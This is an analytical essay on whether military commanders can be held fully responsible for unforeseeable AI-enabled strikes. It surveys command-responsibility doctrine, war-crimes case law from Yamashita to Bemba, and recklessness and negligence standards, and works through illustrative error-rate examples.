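# Can commanders be held fully responsible for AI-enabled strikes they could not foresee?

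## What full responsibility means in a military command

Armed forces hold the commander of each unit, ship or aircraft responsible for everything it does. This covers the commander's own orders, the mistakes of subordinates several ranks down and the state of the equipment. Militaries now use artificial intelligence to find, choose and attack targets. In response to worries about machines that kill, officials in the United States, NATO and elsewhere have extended the old rule, saying that a human remains responsible whatever the software does. Under this full-responsibility doctrine, a commander is responsible for everything the command does, including what its machines do.

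Full responsibility in a military command conflicts with the way people ordinarily blame one another. When a car's brakes fail without warning and someone dies, most people do not blame the driver as they would a drunk driver, because they consider what the driver could have known and controlled. Armed forces decide who is responsible in advance, without considering either. This usually does little harm, because commanders can train, inspect and correct the people under them. But when an AI-enabled strike goes wrong in a way that nobody in command could have predicted, either the commander takes blame that an ordinary observer would find unfair, or nobody meets the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

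### The rule and its wording

The US Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025) states the rule plainly: "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." Commanders delegate authority to subordinates and may hold them accountable for their part, but they keep overall responsibility. A commander can therefore be fully responsible without being the only person responsible. The rule is needed because, if delegating a task also transferred responsibility for it, the officer with the most power over a unit could end up with the least responsibility for what it does.

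The US Navy uses stronger words. Under the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations and Official Records* (2002), a commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute" unless a competent authority or another regulation lifts it, and delegating the details "shall in no way relieve" the officer of it. Neither service limits responsibility to events the commander foresaw or could have foreseen.

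The texts on AI are newer and vaguer. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. The one headed "Responsible" requires its personnel to act with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and keeps them answerable for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed a wider principle. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* holds "human beings" responsible, while the department's version says "DoD personnel", which leaves out a contractor's engineers. The board also listed "outcomes" among the things people are responsible for, and the department dropped that word. Whatever the reason, this removed the term that most directly covers the hard case, in which a person uses a system with every care and still produces a terrible outcome.

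In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI, including that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". This principle depends on other commitments the allies made alongside it: AI applications will be understandable enough to review, engineers will test them within well-defined uses, and operators will be able to switch them off when they behave in unintended ways. NATO kept all six principles when it revised its AI strategy.

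In 2019, a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this over a weapon's entire life cycle. Article 36 (2019), a British non-profit that works on weapons law, judged the principle on human–machine interaction useful "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Seven years later, states have not done that work. In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts meet, ended without a mandate to negotiate rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,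 reported from Geneva that Russia had refused the word "negotiate" and that states settled for elaborating "an instrument" of no fixed legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

Together, the AI texts establish that some human must be accountable, and most of them cover a system's development as well as its use. None of them specifies the commander, but the older command rules do, so when an inquiry stops at the unit, the commander is the person held responsible.

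Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the best short case for holding commanders fully responsible in an interview with The Washington Times (2024). He said that it was no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, but that there would always be "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and who takes responsibility on deploying it. This argument depends on commanders having that understanding. If they know where a system works and where it fails, then using it beyond those limits is a choice, and they can be blamed for it as they would be for any other choice. Martell expected training to supply the knowledge. But the training the newspaper described, from a programme called MIT Horizon, aims to make troops conversant with AI topics within the first few hours, which is far less than they would need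 to know how a particular targeting system behaves over a particular city.

Policy since then has made such understanding harder to gain. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set the goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The Secretary of War listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a model does and what people intend. One of the strategy's seven lead projects will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The 30-day target does not prove that any unit has gone to war with untested software, and the new board for removing barriers cannot waive statutory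 requirements. But a commander whose software keeps changing has to learn the limits of each new version, and can do so only if someone has tested it first.

### Three layers of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean three things, each with its own judge and its own consequences.

| | Who decides | What must be shown | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command accountability | A superior officer | Lost confidence in the person's ability to command | Relief from command, reprimand |
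| Criminal liability | A court-martial, a national court or an international tribunal | A prohibited act or omission, committed with the required state of mind | Conviction and prison |
| State responsibility | Governments by negotiation, or an international court with jurisdiction | A breach of international law by the state | An end to the breach, compensation, acknowledgement |

The doctrine has its main effect through command accountability, which needs no proof of crime. Under US Army rules, a superior may relieve a commander in whom they have lost confidence. Formal counselling normally comes first, a general officer must approve the relief in writing, and if the case rests on a formal investigation, the commander must have a chance to comment before being relieved. The grounds for relief are narrower than the doctrine: misconduct, poor judgment, inability to complete assigned duties,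 and "other similar reasons". These are personal failings, and a bad result is not among them. So under the Army's own rules, a commander can be responsible for a strike without having given grounds for relief. Superiors may not keep to that distinction when a strike has killed the wrong people, because "lost confidence" can be interpreted broadly.

A commander can be criminally liable directly, for a strike he or she ordered, authorised or carried out, or through superior responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Both forms of liability require mens rea, the state of mind that makes an act a crime, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Gerald Mako argues in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that opaque systems make both hard to establish, because programmers can say they did not foresee the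 failure and commanders do not control a machine in the way the law requires them to control subordinates.

Mako doubts that holding the state responsible closes the gap, because a machine's unpredictable act is hard to attribute to a state. This seems too pessimistic. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, including the soldiers who launch a weapon, even if the weapon then does something they didn't expect. The practical obstacles he lists are more serious, because governments have immunity in many courts and classify the evidence about a system's design and training data. A finding against a state also leaves open which of its officials, if any, deserved blame.

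### Weapons that select and software that advises

What a commander could have known also depends on what the machine was doing. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Mako counts naval mines as an early example, and some warships carry defences that detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without a human command, though a sailor "on the loop" can override them. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and a human "in the loop" approves them. Some weapons are harder to classify, such as the Israeli Harop, which circles over an area until it detects something that meets preset conditions.

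The last human decision comes at a different point in each type. The commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses the area, the period and the kind of target, but may never see the specific object it hits. With decision support, a person approves each target. The approval looks like any other military decision made by a named person, but that person may have little information beyond the software's output.

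Navy regulations have long treated a harbour pilot, who guides a ship through local waters, as "merely an adviser" whose presence on board does not relieve the captain of responsibility. Targeting software looks like a similar adviser, except that a captain can question a pilot and can prefer a licensed one, as the regulations advise. The Panama Canal is an exception to the rule, because the pilot there has control of the ship's navigation and movement. So even "absolute" responsibility has followed control when control plainly passed to another person. With an autonomous weapon, the commander can lose control without it passing to another person who could take on the responsibility.

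### Four ways a strike can be unforeseeable

"Nobody could have foreseen it" can describe several situations, which affect blame differently. An error can be a foreseeable risk without being a foreseeable event, because a commander can know that errors of some kind will happen without knowing that this one will happen now.

Sometimes a commander knows a system's error rate but cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong. In 2026, a contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagined a partner nation's model recommending a target with a confidence of 0.94. If that number is a true probability, six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong, and the officer cannot know whether this is one of them. The risk was foreseeable even though the particular mistake was not, so it makes much more sense to blame whoever decided that six in a hundred was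 acceptable than to blame anyone for failing to spot that mistake.

In other cases the system meets conditions outside its tests, so nobody knows its error rate there. NATO promises reliability only for the uses a system was designed for, and wars create situations outside those uses. A commander knows only what the testers passed on about the tests, so a fair judgement of the commander depends on whether there was a warning and how far down the chain of command it got.

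A commander may also be unable to inspect a system's reasoning. Mako notes that even developers cannot fully explain the internal workings of deep-learning models. A commander who sees a recommendation without the reasons for it cannot tell whether it is sound or only happens to be right. Investigators face the same problem after the strike.

Finally, a commander may have no time to check. The imagined officer in The Cove has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and a legal adviser has thirty seconds to give advice, on a target picture that strangers in a partner's intelligence cell spent sixteen hours building. One radio call might be enough to expose an error. Such a failure is foreseeable in principle, but not by that officer in ninety seconds. It matters whether an incoming missile forced the time limit or a headquarters chose it in order to strike more targets per day. The author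 complains that Australia has published no standard of careful use for an officer in this position, who is fully responsible for recommendations that he or she "neither built nor reviewed".

### Telling accountability from scapegoating

Scapegoating is blaming a person who had no fair chance to know or prevent, while those who made the failure likely go unexamined. After any given strike, four questions help to tell it from accountability:

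1. Did the person who took the blame have a fair chance to know of the failure or to prevent it?
2. Did the inquiry reach those who designed, bought or tested the system, or trained its users?
3. Did the government or the armed force give a public explanation?
4. Did anything change afterwards in the equipment, the training or the rules?

Only the first question concerns fairness to the commander, and the questions can have different answers. A navy might relieve a captain who could not have foreseen the strike, and fix the software within a month. Later crews would be safer, but the captain would still have been treated unfairly. An inquiry might also correctly clear everyone in the unit without ever examining the system's supply contract. The question about public explanation is included because relief from command is a matter between officers. The families of the dead are outside the chain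 of command and may learn only that someone lost a post.

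## When the law holds a commander liable for what subordinates do

Superior responsibility is the part of criminal law closest to the full-responsibility doctrine. Courts developed it after the Second World War to deal with generals whose troops had murdered civilians and prisoners on a large scale. It now appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), in the statutes of the United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Some lawyers have proposed using it when an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody else seems guilty.

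A prosecutor must prove four elements: that the accused had effective control over subordinates; that those subordinates committed a crime or were about to; that the accused knew this or ought to have known it, a standard that courts word differently; and that the accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime.

### Effective control

The ICC defines effective control as the "material ability to prevent or repress" crimes or to refer them to the authorities (quoted in Spadaro, 2023, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*). Rank or influence is not enough. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, Zejnil Delalić had coordinated forces in the area, but the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) acquitted him because prosecutors could not show that the camp's staff were his subordinates. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) affirmed the acquittal.

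Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a weapon could be a subordinate. They are writing about software that picks its own targets inside an enemy's networks, such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that found particular Siemens controllers at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and wrecked centrifuges there, with no link back to its operators. Soldiers also make their own decisions, they reason, and are still subordinates because they act within a system of orders, supervision and correction. A commander can give such a weapon instructions, change them, monitor the results and withdraw it. Although this control is technical rather than personal, they consider it the same kind of control.

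Spadaro replies that commanders decide where, when and against what to use all their weapons, and that this doesn't make a howitzer a subordinate. The ICC's trial judges once listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to promote, remove or discipline members of a force. She considers the list largely specific to humans. Commanders can't deter a weapon by threatening to punish it, or send it for trial.

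Her point about punishment is weaker than the one about ordinary weapons. The court's definition joins the abilities with "or", so one is enough, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can at least prevent. Buchan and Tsagourias add that the same judges defined "repress" with words such as "subdue" and "restrain", which would cover patching a weapon or withdrawing it from the field. But they don't explain why a commander's power to aim, limit and recall a weapon should make it a subordinate if it is autonomous but not if it is a guided missile.

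They also concede that a commander may lack effective control when a weapon works inside a closed network, makes decisions too quickly or sends back more data than anyone can read, and certainly lacks it when a "rogue" weapon pursues a goal outside its instructions. A commander is least likely to foresee the harm in these situations, so even if courts accepted the extension, it would fail in the cases its supporters most need it to cover.

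### The subordinate's crime

Most war crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, which the ICC's appeal judges have read as requiring virtual certainty that the result will follow. A machine has no intent, and neither does an operator who honestly believes the weapon is attacking a tank when it is attacking a bus. A superior's liability derives from the subordinate's crime, so Spadaro concludes that the superior is not liable if the operator committed none. The second element therefore fails for a pure malfunction, whatever the commander knew.

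The requirement that a subordinate commit a crime can be met if a human subordinate is at fault. An operator might aim the weapon at civilians on purpose, or a programmer might write code meant to produce unlawful attacks. Some offences also require less than intent. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, and under the Red Cross commentary, that word includes recklessness. An operator who has watched a weapon lock on to buses and launches it again beside a bus station may therefore commit a crime that the commander had a duty to stop.

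Buchan and Tsagourias try to solve the problem of missing intent in two ways. One is to argue that a weapon can itself have knowledge, since it is "aware" of what it senses and of the effects written into its code. Even if this is right, a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank hasn't recognised the bus, so on their own account it doesn't know that it is attacking civilians. The argument would therefore cover a weapon that works as designed but not one that misidentifies its target.

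They prefer to define a crime, for this purpose, as only the outward wrongful act, and say the state of mind behind it matters only for deciding whom to punish. They point out that a superior can be liable even when the soldier who killed has an excuse such as mental impairment, and that prosecutors need not identify the individual perpetrators. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptions for people who could normally be guilty, while a machine could never be guilty.

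Separating the act from the intent raises a further problem. If guards torture prisoners, the act shows that a crime took place, even if nobody can name the guards. A strike that kills civilians does not by itself show a crime, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths and does not treat every honest mistake as a crime. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) gives the example of a satellite-guided bomb that hits a civilian building because of a guidance fault. He judges that this is probably not a violation, because the pilot and commander didn't aim at the building and reasonably relied on the guidance. A court that ignored state of mind could not distinguish that accident from a deliberate attack on the same building.

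Buchan and Tsagourias also want courts to use superior responsibility to punish commanders for their own neglect of duty rather than for sharing in their subordinates' crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal took this view in its *Halilović* judgment. This approach makes the doctrine fairer because the sentence reflects what the commander failed to do. However, the judges still described that neglect as a failure to act against subordinates' crimes.

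### What the commander had to know

Courts have disagreed most about the knowledge element, and a claim that nobody could have foreseen the event depends on it. Their earliest case came closest to liability without fault.

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines from October 1944, while troops there massacred civilians. Prosecutors counted more than 25,000 dead in one province. A US military commission tried him in Manila in late 1945. According to *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, the account in the United Nations law reports, he testified that he had neither ordered the crimes nor heard of them, and that the American advance had cut his communications. The prosecution argued that he must have known of crimes so widespread, and that if he had not, he had a duty to find out. The commission called it "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer because one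 soldier commits a murder, but it found that Yamashita had "failed to provide effective control" of his troops "as was required by the circumstances" and sentenced him to hang.

The commission sentenced Yamashita to hang without stating whether he knew of the killings. His lawyers, appealing for clemency, said that it had found at worst "unintentional ordinary negligence" and had created a new crime. The US Supreme Court declined to weigh the evidence and held only that the law of war obliges commanders to take the measures within their power to control their troops. The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* includes extracts from the dissent of Justice Frank Murphy, who restated the charge as "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". He said the forces bringing it had themselves destroyed the general's means of control. The commission may have inferred knowledge from the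 scale of the killing. If it did not, it punished Yamashita for losing control of an army under attack.

Two American tribunals at Nuremberg that tried German generals in 1948 were more careful about command liability. In the Hostage case, against Wilhelm List and other commanders in the Balkans, the judges held that a commander could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that had reached his headquarters. If the reports were inadequate, he had to demand better ones. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) records that the judges in the High Command case required a "personal dereliction". A failure to supervise was criminal only if it showed a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing, amounting to acquiescence. The judges observed that nobody could charge the President of the United States with every crime by an American soldier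 merely because he is commander-in-chief. Citizendium's *High Command Case (NMT)* lists eleven convictions and two acquittals.

The High Command judges also said that a commander "has the right to assume" that responsible subordinates will carry out their tasks legally. This is a problem for classifying autonomous weapons as subordinates, because their commanders could then claim the same right to trust them, a defence that users of unreliable guns do not have.

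The most lenient standard came from a US court-martial. Captain Ernest Medina commanded the company that killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. At his trial in 1971, the judge instructed the panel that it could hold him liable for his men's killings only if he actually knew of them and wrongfully failed to intervene. Under that instruction, a commander who should have known of the killings but did not was not guilty of them. The panel acquitted Medina.

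Additional Protocol I took a middle position. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches and to make sure their troops know the rules. Article 86 makes superiors responsible for failing to do what they feasibly could to stop a breach if they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it supports many of its provisions.

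The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute used the phrase "had reason to know", and the Čelebići judges tied it to information that the commander actually had, even if it was not conclusive. According to Crimes of War, a website on the law of armed conflict, the trial judgment held that a superior could not remain "wilfully blind" to signs of crime and had to investigate if the signs called for it. But the appeal judges refused to convict commanders merely for failing to look for information in the first place. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges followed them in 2002 and required "some general information in his possession" that would put the accused on notice, according to an extract in the IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a database entry from the body that succeeded both tribunals. A later judgment quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which collects international case law, set the threshold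 at information "sufficiently alarming" to justify further inquiry.

That threshold would probably separate a specific warning about a weapon from a general worry. A report that the system had twice selected an ambulance in exercises should put any commander on notice. Knowing that all software has faults should not be enough, because every officer who uses a computer would then always be on notice.

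The Rome Statute goes further. Article 28 makes military commanders liable if, "owing to the circumstances at the time", they "should have known". In 2009 the ICC's pre-trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba read this as an "active duty" to find out what the troops were doing, even if no information had reached the commander. Buchan and Tsagourias call this a negligence standard. Negligence is still a kind of fault, because the court must ask what a reasonable commander in that position would have found out. But it is a low degree of fault for a conviction linked to murder or rape. The ICC's trial judges later convicted Bemba without settling what "should have known" means.

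### Necessary and reasonable measures

Bemba led a Congolese militia whose soldiers killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges found that he knew of the crimes and had done too little about them. According to Mbokani, a Congolese law professor, they convicted him unanimously in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018) says the majority addressed only one ground of appeal, whether the conviction went beyond the charges, and part of another, whether Bemba had failed to take the measures required of him.

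The majority held that a court may not blame a commander for the measures he or she took "merely because of shortfalls in their execution", as quoted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018). A commander who sets up an independent inquiry that achieves little is not automatically at fault. Fault depends on whether the shortcomings were serious and whether the commander knew of them and could have corrected them. The majority also considered how hard it is to investigate troops in another country. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* called the majority's explanations problematic. Even so, they moved the law further from liability without fault, because a commander who acts reasonably but gets a bad result has a defence.

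The same test would suit weapons fairly well. Before launch, the commander can limit the area and hours of operation, load a list of protected sites and check that someone can abort the attack. Afterwards, the commander can report a fault and take the weapon out of service. In between, the commander may be unable to do anything if the weapon selects a target and fires within a fraction of a second, or has lost its communications. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns that at such speeds it may be impossible to prove a criminal state of mind. A court would then have to judge the commander almost entirely on the preparations.

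Spadaro argues that after a first malfunction, both the operator and the superior are on notice, and the superior may have to suspend use of the system until it is reprogrammed. If the operator knowingly keeps using it and commits a crime, a superior who let this happen can be liable. However, international courts have not held new commanders liable for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias would at least require a new commander who learns of earlier unlawful attacks to reassess the weapon before using it again.

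### The duty to inform oneself

Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, doubts that the "should have known" standard can work for autonomous weapons, because commanders often lack the expertise to anticipate what a system will do. Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept ignorance of technology as an excuse. They expect a reasonable commander to learn a weapon's capabilities and limits, follow reports of defects and question its output. This would also counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. A commander who does all this and still reaches a reasonable but wrong conclusion is not liable.

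The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the duty covers the foreseeable risk of misidentification even when a particular error cannot be foreseen. Zamani is right that no officer can work out from a neural network which vehicle it will misidentify on a given day. But an officer can ask how often it misidentified vehicles in tests, in what light and on what kind of road.

Miller, a US Army lawyer, derives a design standard from this. Diplomats have argued for years about what "meaningful human control" over weapons means without agreeing, and he defines it as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Under his standard, commanders must be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. He imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon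 that raises false alarms slightly more often than a human would. Its commander might confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep cars out. Nearer the towns, the commander might send helicopters with human pilots instead.

Miller's proposal does not require the weapon to be a subordinate, so Spadaro's objection does not defeat it. Spadaro herself draws similar duties from the case law: to train operators in how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off, and to obtain reports on its attacks. Her view that a superior's duties matter even where criminal liability fails seems the soundest in the dispute.

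Miller is less convincing on what happens after an accident. He accepts that a commander is not liable for an unforeseeable action, but says that an action can be unforeseeable only the first time. Whether a later failure was foreseeable depends on what counts as the same failure. A weapon that confuses buses with tanks in rain may later confuse ambulances with missile launchers in snow, and each software update can introduce new failures. Miller also suggests that commanders could be criminally liable if they fail to investigate a malfunction and keep using the weapon. National law may punish that as neglect of duty, but superior responsibility would still require a subordinate's crime. An investigation may also find nothing if nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. Miller concludes that commanders would then have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

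A duty to inform oneself would matter most where the knowledge existed and the commander never asked for it. If a test report showed that the system misread buses at dusk, and the commander launched it at dusk without requesting the report, saying "I didn't know" would admit neglect. If headquarters had withheld the report, or assured the commander that the system was reliable, the fault would lie higher up unless the commander had reason to doubt the assurance. If nobody had run the test, a commander who asked would at least have learned that. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not deploy an untested weapon. This assumes a freedom many officers lack, since their superiors usually choose the equipment and may order them to use it.

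Under the *Navy Regulations*, a captain whose weapon misfires without warning is as responsible as one who ignored three test reports. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, the first captain is not liable by any standard that courts have adopted since Yamashita, because that captain had no reason to know. The second can be liable under this doctrine, but only if a subordinate committed a crime.

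## When the person who authorises a strike is liable for a mistake

A commander who personally orders or approves a strike can be guilty of a war crime even if no subordinate is. Under this direct liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether a weapon can be a subordinate, because it considers only what the commander did, knew and intended. Direct liability also covers an officer who approves a target that software proposed, since the approval is the officer's own act.

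A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, however independent the weapon is. Ohlin (2016) points out in *The Combatant's Stance* that courts already convict people who commit crimes through others. An Israeli court convicted Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Europe's Jews to the death camps, as someone who directed a bureaucracy rather than merely served in it. If a whole organisation can be the instrument of one person's crime, so can a robot, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Liability is harder to decide when the commander meant to hit something else.

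### Intent and knowledge

Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and says a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court went further for attacks on civilians and required that the attacker meant to hit them. An officer who mistakes a bus for a tank is therefore not guilty of this crime, though judges can infer intent if the attacker made no attempt to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

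A separate crime covers incidental civilian deaths in an attack on a genuine military target. The attacker must have known that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. This crime rarely applies when a system has misidentified its target, because the attacker usually expected no civilians to be there.

The treaties also differ on people who fail to stop a weapon. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a case studied by its researcher Marta Bo, in which an autonomous weapon programmed to attack tanks goes for a bus full of civilians instead. Suppose the operator launched it in good faith, saw it turn towards the bus and did not press the abort button. As Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains, the crime in Additional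 Protocol I requires death or serious injury, and a person can in principle commit such a crime by letting that result happen. The crime in the Rome Statute is directing the attack, whatever its result, and the operator directed this attack at a tank. Prosecutors would therefore have a better case under the protocol.

### Recklessness

A reckless person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Continental European law has a similar concept, dolus eventualis, which applies to someone who foresees a possible result and accepts it. Recklessness, in either form, is the most plausible charge against a commander whose AI system kills the wrong people, because few officers want to kill civilians but many will knowingly use imperfect systems.

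Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute. Ohlin attributes the dispute partly to training, because continental lawyers learn to treat dolus eventualis as a form of intent and read it into Article 30, while common-law lawyers do not. At the ICC, pre-trial judges accepted dolus eventualis in 2007 in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. Different pre-trial judges rejected it in the Bemba case in 2009, and so did Lubanga's trial judges in 2012. The court now reads the statute as normally requiring more than recklessness.

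The Yugoslavia tribunal was stricter with commanders than the ICC. It tried General Stanislav Galić for the shelling and sniping of civilians in besieged Sarajevo, and in 2003 the trial judges agreed with the Red Cross commentary that recklessness is enough for "wilfully" attacking civilians, but negligence is not. The same strike could therefore have led to a conviction at the tribunal and an acquittal at the ICC.

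Ohlin expects reckless deployment to be the most likely case and thinks international law has no fair way to punish it. American criminal codes typically distinguish murder from manslaughter, but an international court would have to convict a reckless commander of the same war crime as someone who shot prisoners on purpose. Judges could pass a lighter sentence, but Ohlin objects that the name of the offence should also reflect the degree of guilt. He considers convicting the commander as an accomplice, but an accomplice needs a guilty principal, and the only possible principal here is a machine. He therefore proposes a lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime, but admits that the ICC's member states are unlikely to create one.

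Such an offence might apply to fewer people than Ohlin hopes. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute* summarises an article by Bo, who concluded that in most cases where humans and machines select targets together, even the standard of dolus eventualis would not be met. One reason is that working with the machine changes what its operators perceive. To accept a risk, a person must notice it, and an officer who trusts the software may not. Automation bias could then work as a defence, because the more officers trust the machine, the harder it is to show that they were reckless.

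### Honest mistakes and the reasonable commander

A mistake of fact defeats a charge if it means the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) gives the examples of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, believing it is an enemy tank, and a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, believing they are Taliban fighters. Neither has committed a war crime if the belief was genuine, even if it was grossly negligent.

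This is clear when someone is certain, but an officer who thinks a vehicle is probably a tank, while seeing a real chance that it is a bus, may be reckless. Software can make that doubt harder to deny. The imagined Australian officer whose screen showed a confidence of 0.94 could not claim to have been sure. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can make it easier to hold commanders to account by recording the information considered and the options rejected, whereas memory, fear and time pressure have always obscured human decisions.

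Courts also judge a commander on the information available at the time. The rule goes back to the Hostage case, in which one defendant was General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated in 1944. He expected the Soviet army to pursue him, but it did not. The judges acquitted him on this charge because the danger had looked real to him, even if his judgment was wrong. In Galić's case, the Yugoslavia tribunal added that an attacker must make "reasonable use" of the information available, so ignorance is no defence if the commander could have learned the facts by asking one question.

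The reasonable-commander test is objective, based on what a competent officer would have concluded, but the mental element of a war crime depends on what the accused officer actually thought. An honest but unreasonable mistake can therefore violate the law of armed conflict without being a war crime. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict. US Central Command said that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people but put none of them on trial.

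### Negligence in American military law

American courts-martial can punish mistakes that fall short of recklessness. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members are guilty of dereliction of duty if they deliberately or negligently fail to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. The maximum confinement for neglect is three months, or 18 months if it leads to death or serious injury. Ineptitude is a defence, so officers who honestly did their best but were not good enough are not guilty.

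Negligent homicide, an offence under Article 134, requires only simple negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonably careful person would have in the same circumstances. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Involuntary manslaughter carries up to ten years, but prosecutors must usually prove culpable negligence, a disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. Both offences require an unlawful killing, so they do not cover every civilian death in a lawful attack.

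On paper, these offences close much of the gap that international law leaves, because a commander who should have checked and did not can go to prison, but the armed forces decide whether to bring charges. In April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar and killed four of them. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter and dereliction. It later dropped the manslaughter charges, and in 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction at a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and took about $5,700 of his pay. Schmidt had killed soldiers from an allied country that was angry and demanding answers, and foreign civilians have much less influence over an American prosecutor than an ally does.

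### Two commanders and one error rate

An example shows how differently these standards treat foreseeable risks and foreseeable events. Suppose that a targeting system misidentifies 2% of targets in tests, and that each misidentification leads to a strike on civilians. If Colonel Ames uses it for 200 engagements, Ames should expect four such strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Ames can be almost certain that the system will kill civilians, but any single strike has only a 2% chance of being a mistake.

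A court would consider each attack separately, and Ames expected each one to hit a military target. The combined risk of 98% is close to virtual certainty, but it would therefore not show that Ames had the knowledge Article 30 requires. Nor did Ames mean to hit civilians, which the judges in Katanga's case required. Adding the risks together would also be impractical, because any weapon will eventually kill the wrong people if an army uses it often enough, and every general in a long war would become a criminal.

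Recklessness is a closer question, because Ames certainly knew of the risk. The answer depends on whether the risk was justified. If human crews misidentify 5% of targets in the same conditions, using the system may be the more careful choice. If most of the errors happen at dusk and Ames could have waited until morning, using it then starts to look reckless, and a court-martial could call it negligent even if Ames never thought about the time of day. No agreed limit settles the matter. Marta Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have not agreed what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful in itself.

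Suppose Colonel Baker takes the same system to another war, where dust, unfamiliar vehicles or enemy decoys raise its true error rate to 10%. Nobody tells Baker, who plans ten engagements and believes the chance of at least one error is about 18%, when it is actually about 65%. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, gives an example of how this can happen. A weapon that has worked well in several conflicts destroys a house in Sana'a and kills ten civilians, because it has learned from earlier fighting that snipers use houses of that kind. Soldiers who knew the street would have doubted that a sniper was using the house, because glare from a glass building spoils a sniper's view at the hours when American patrols pass.

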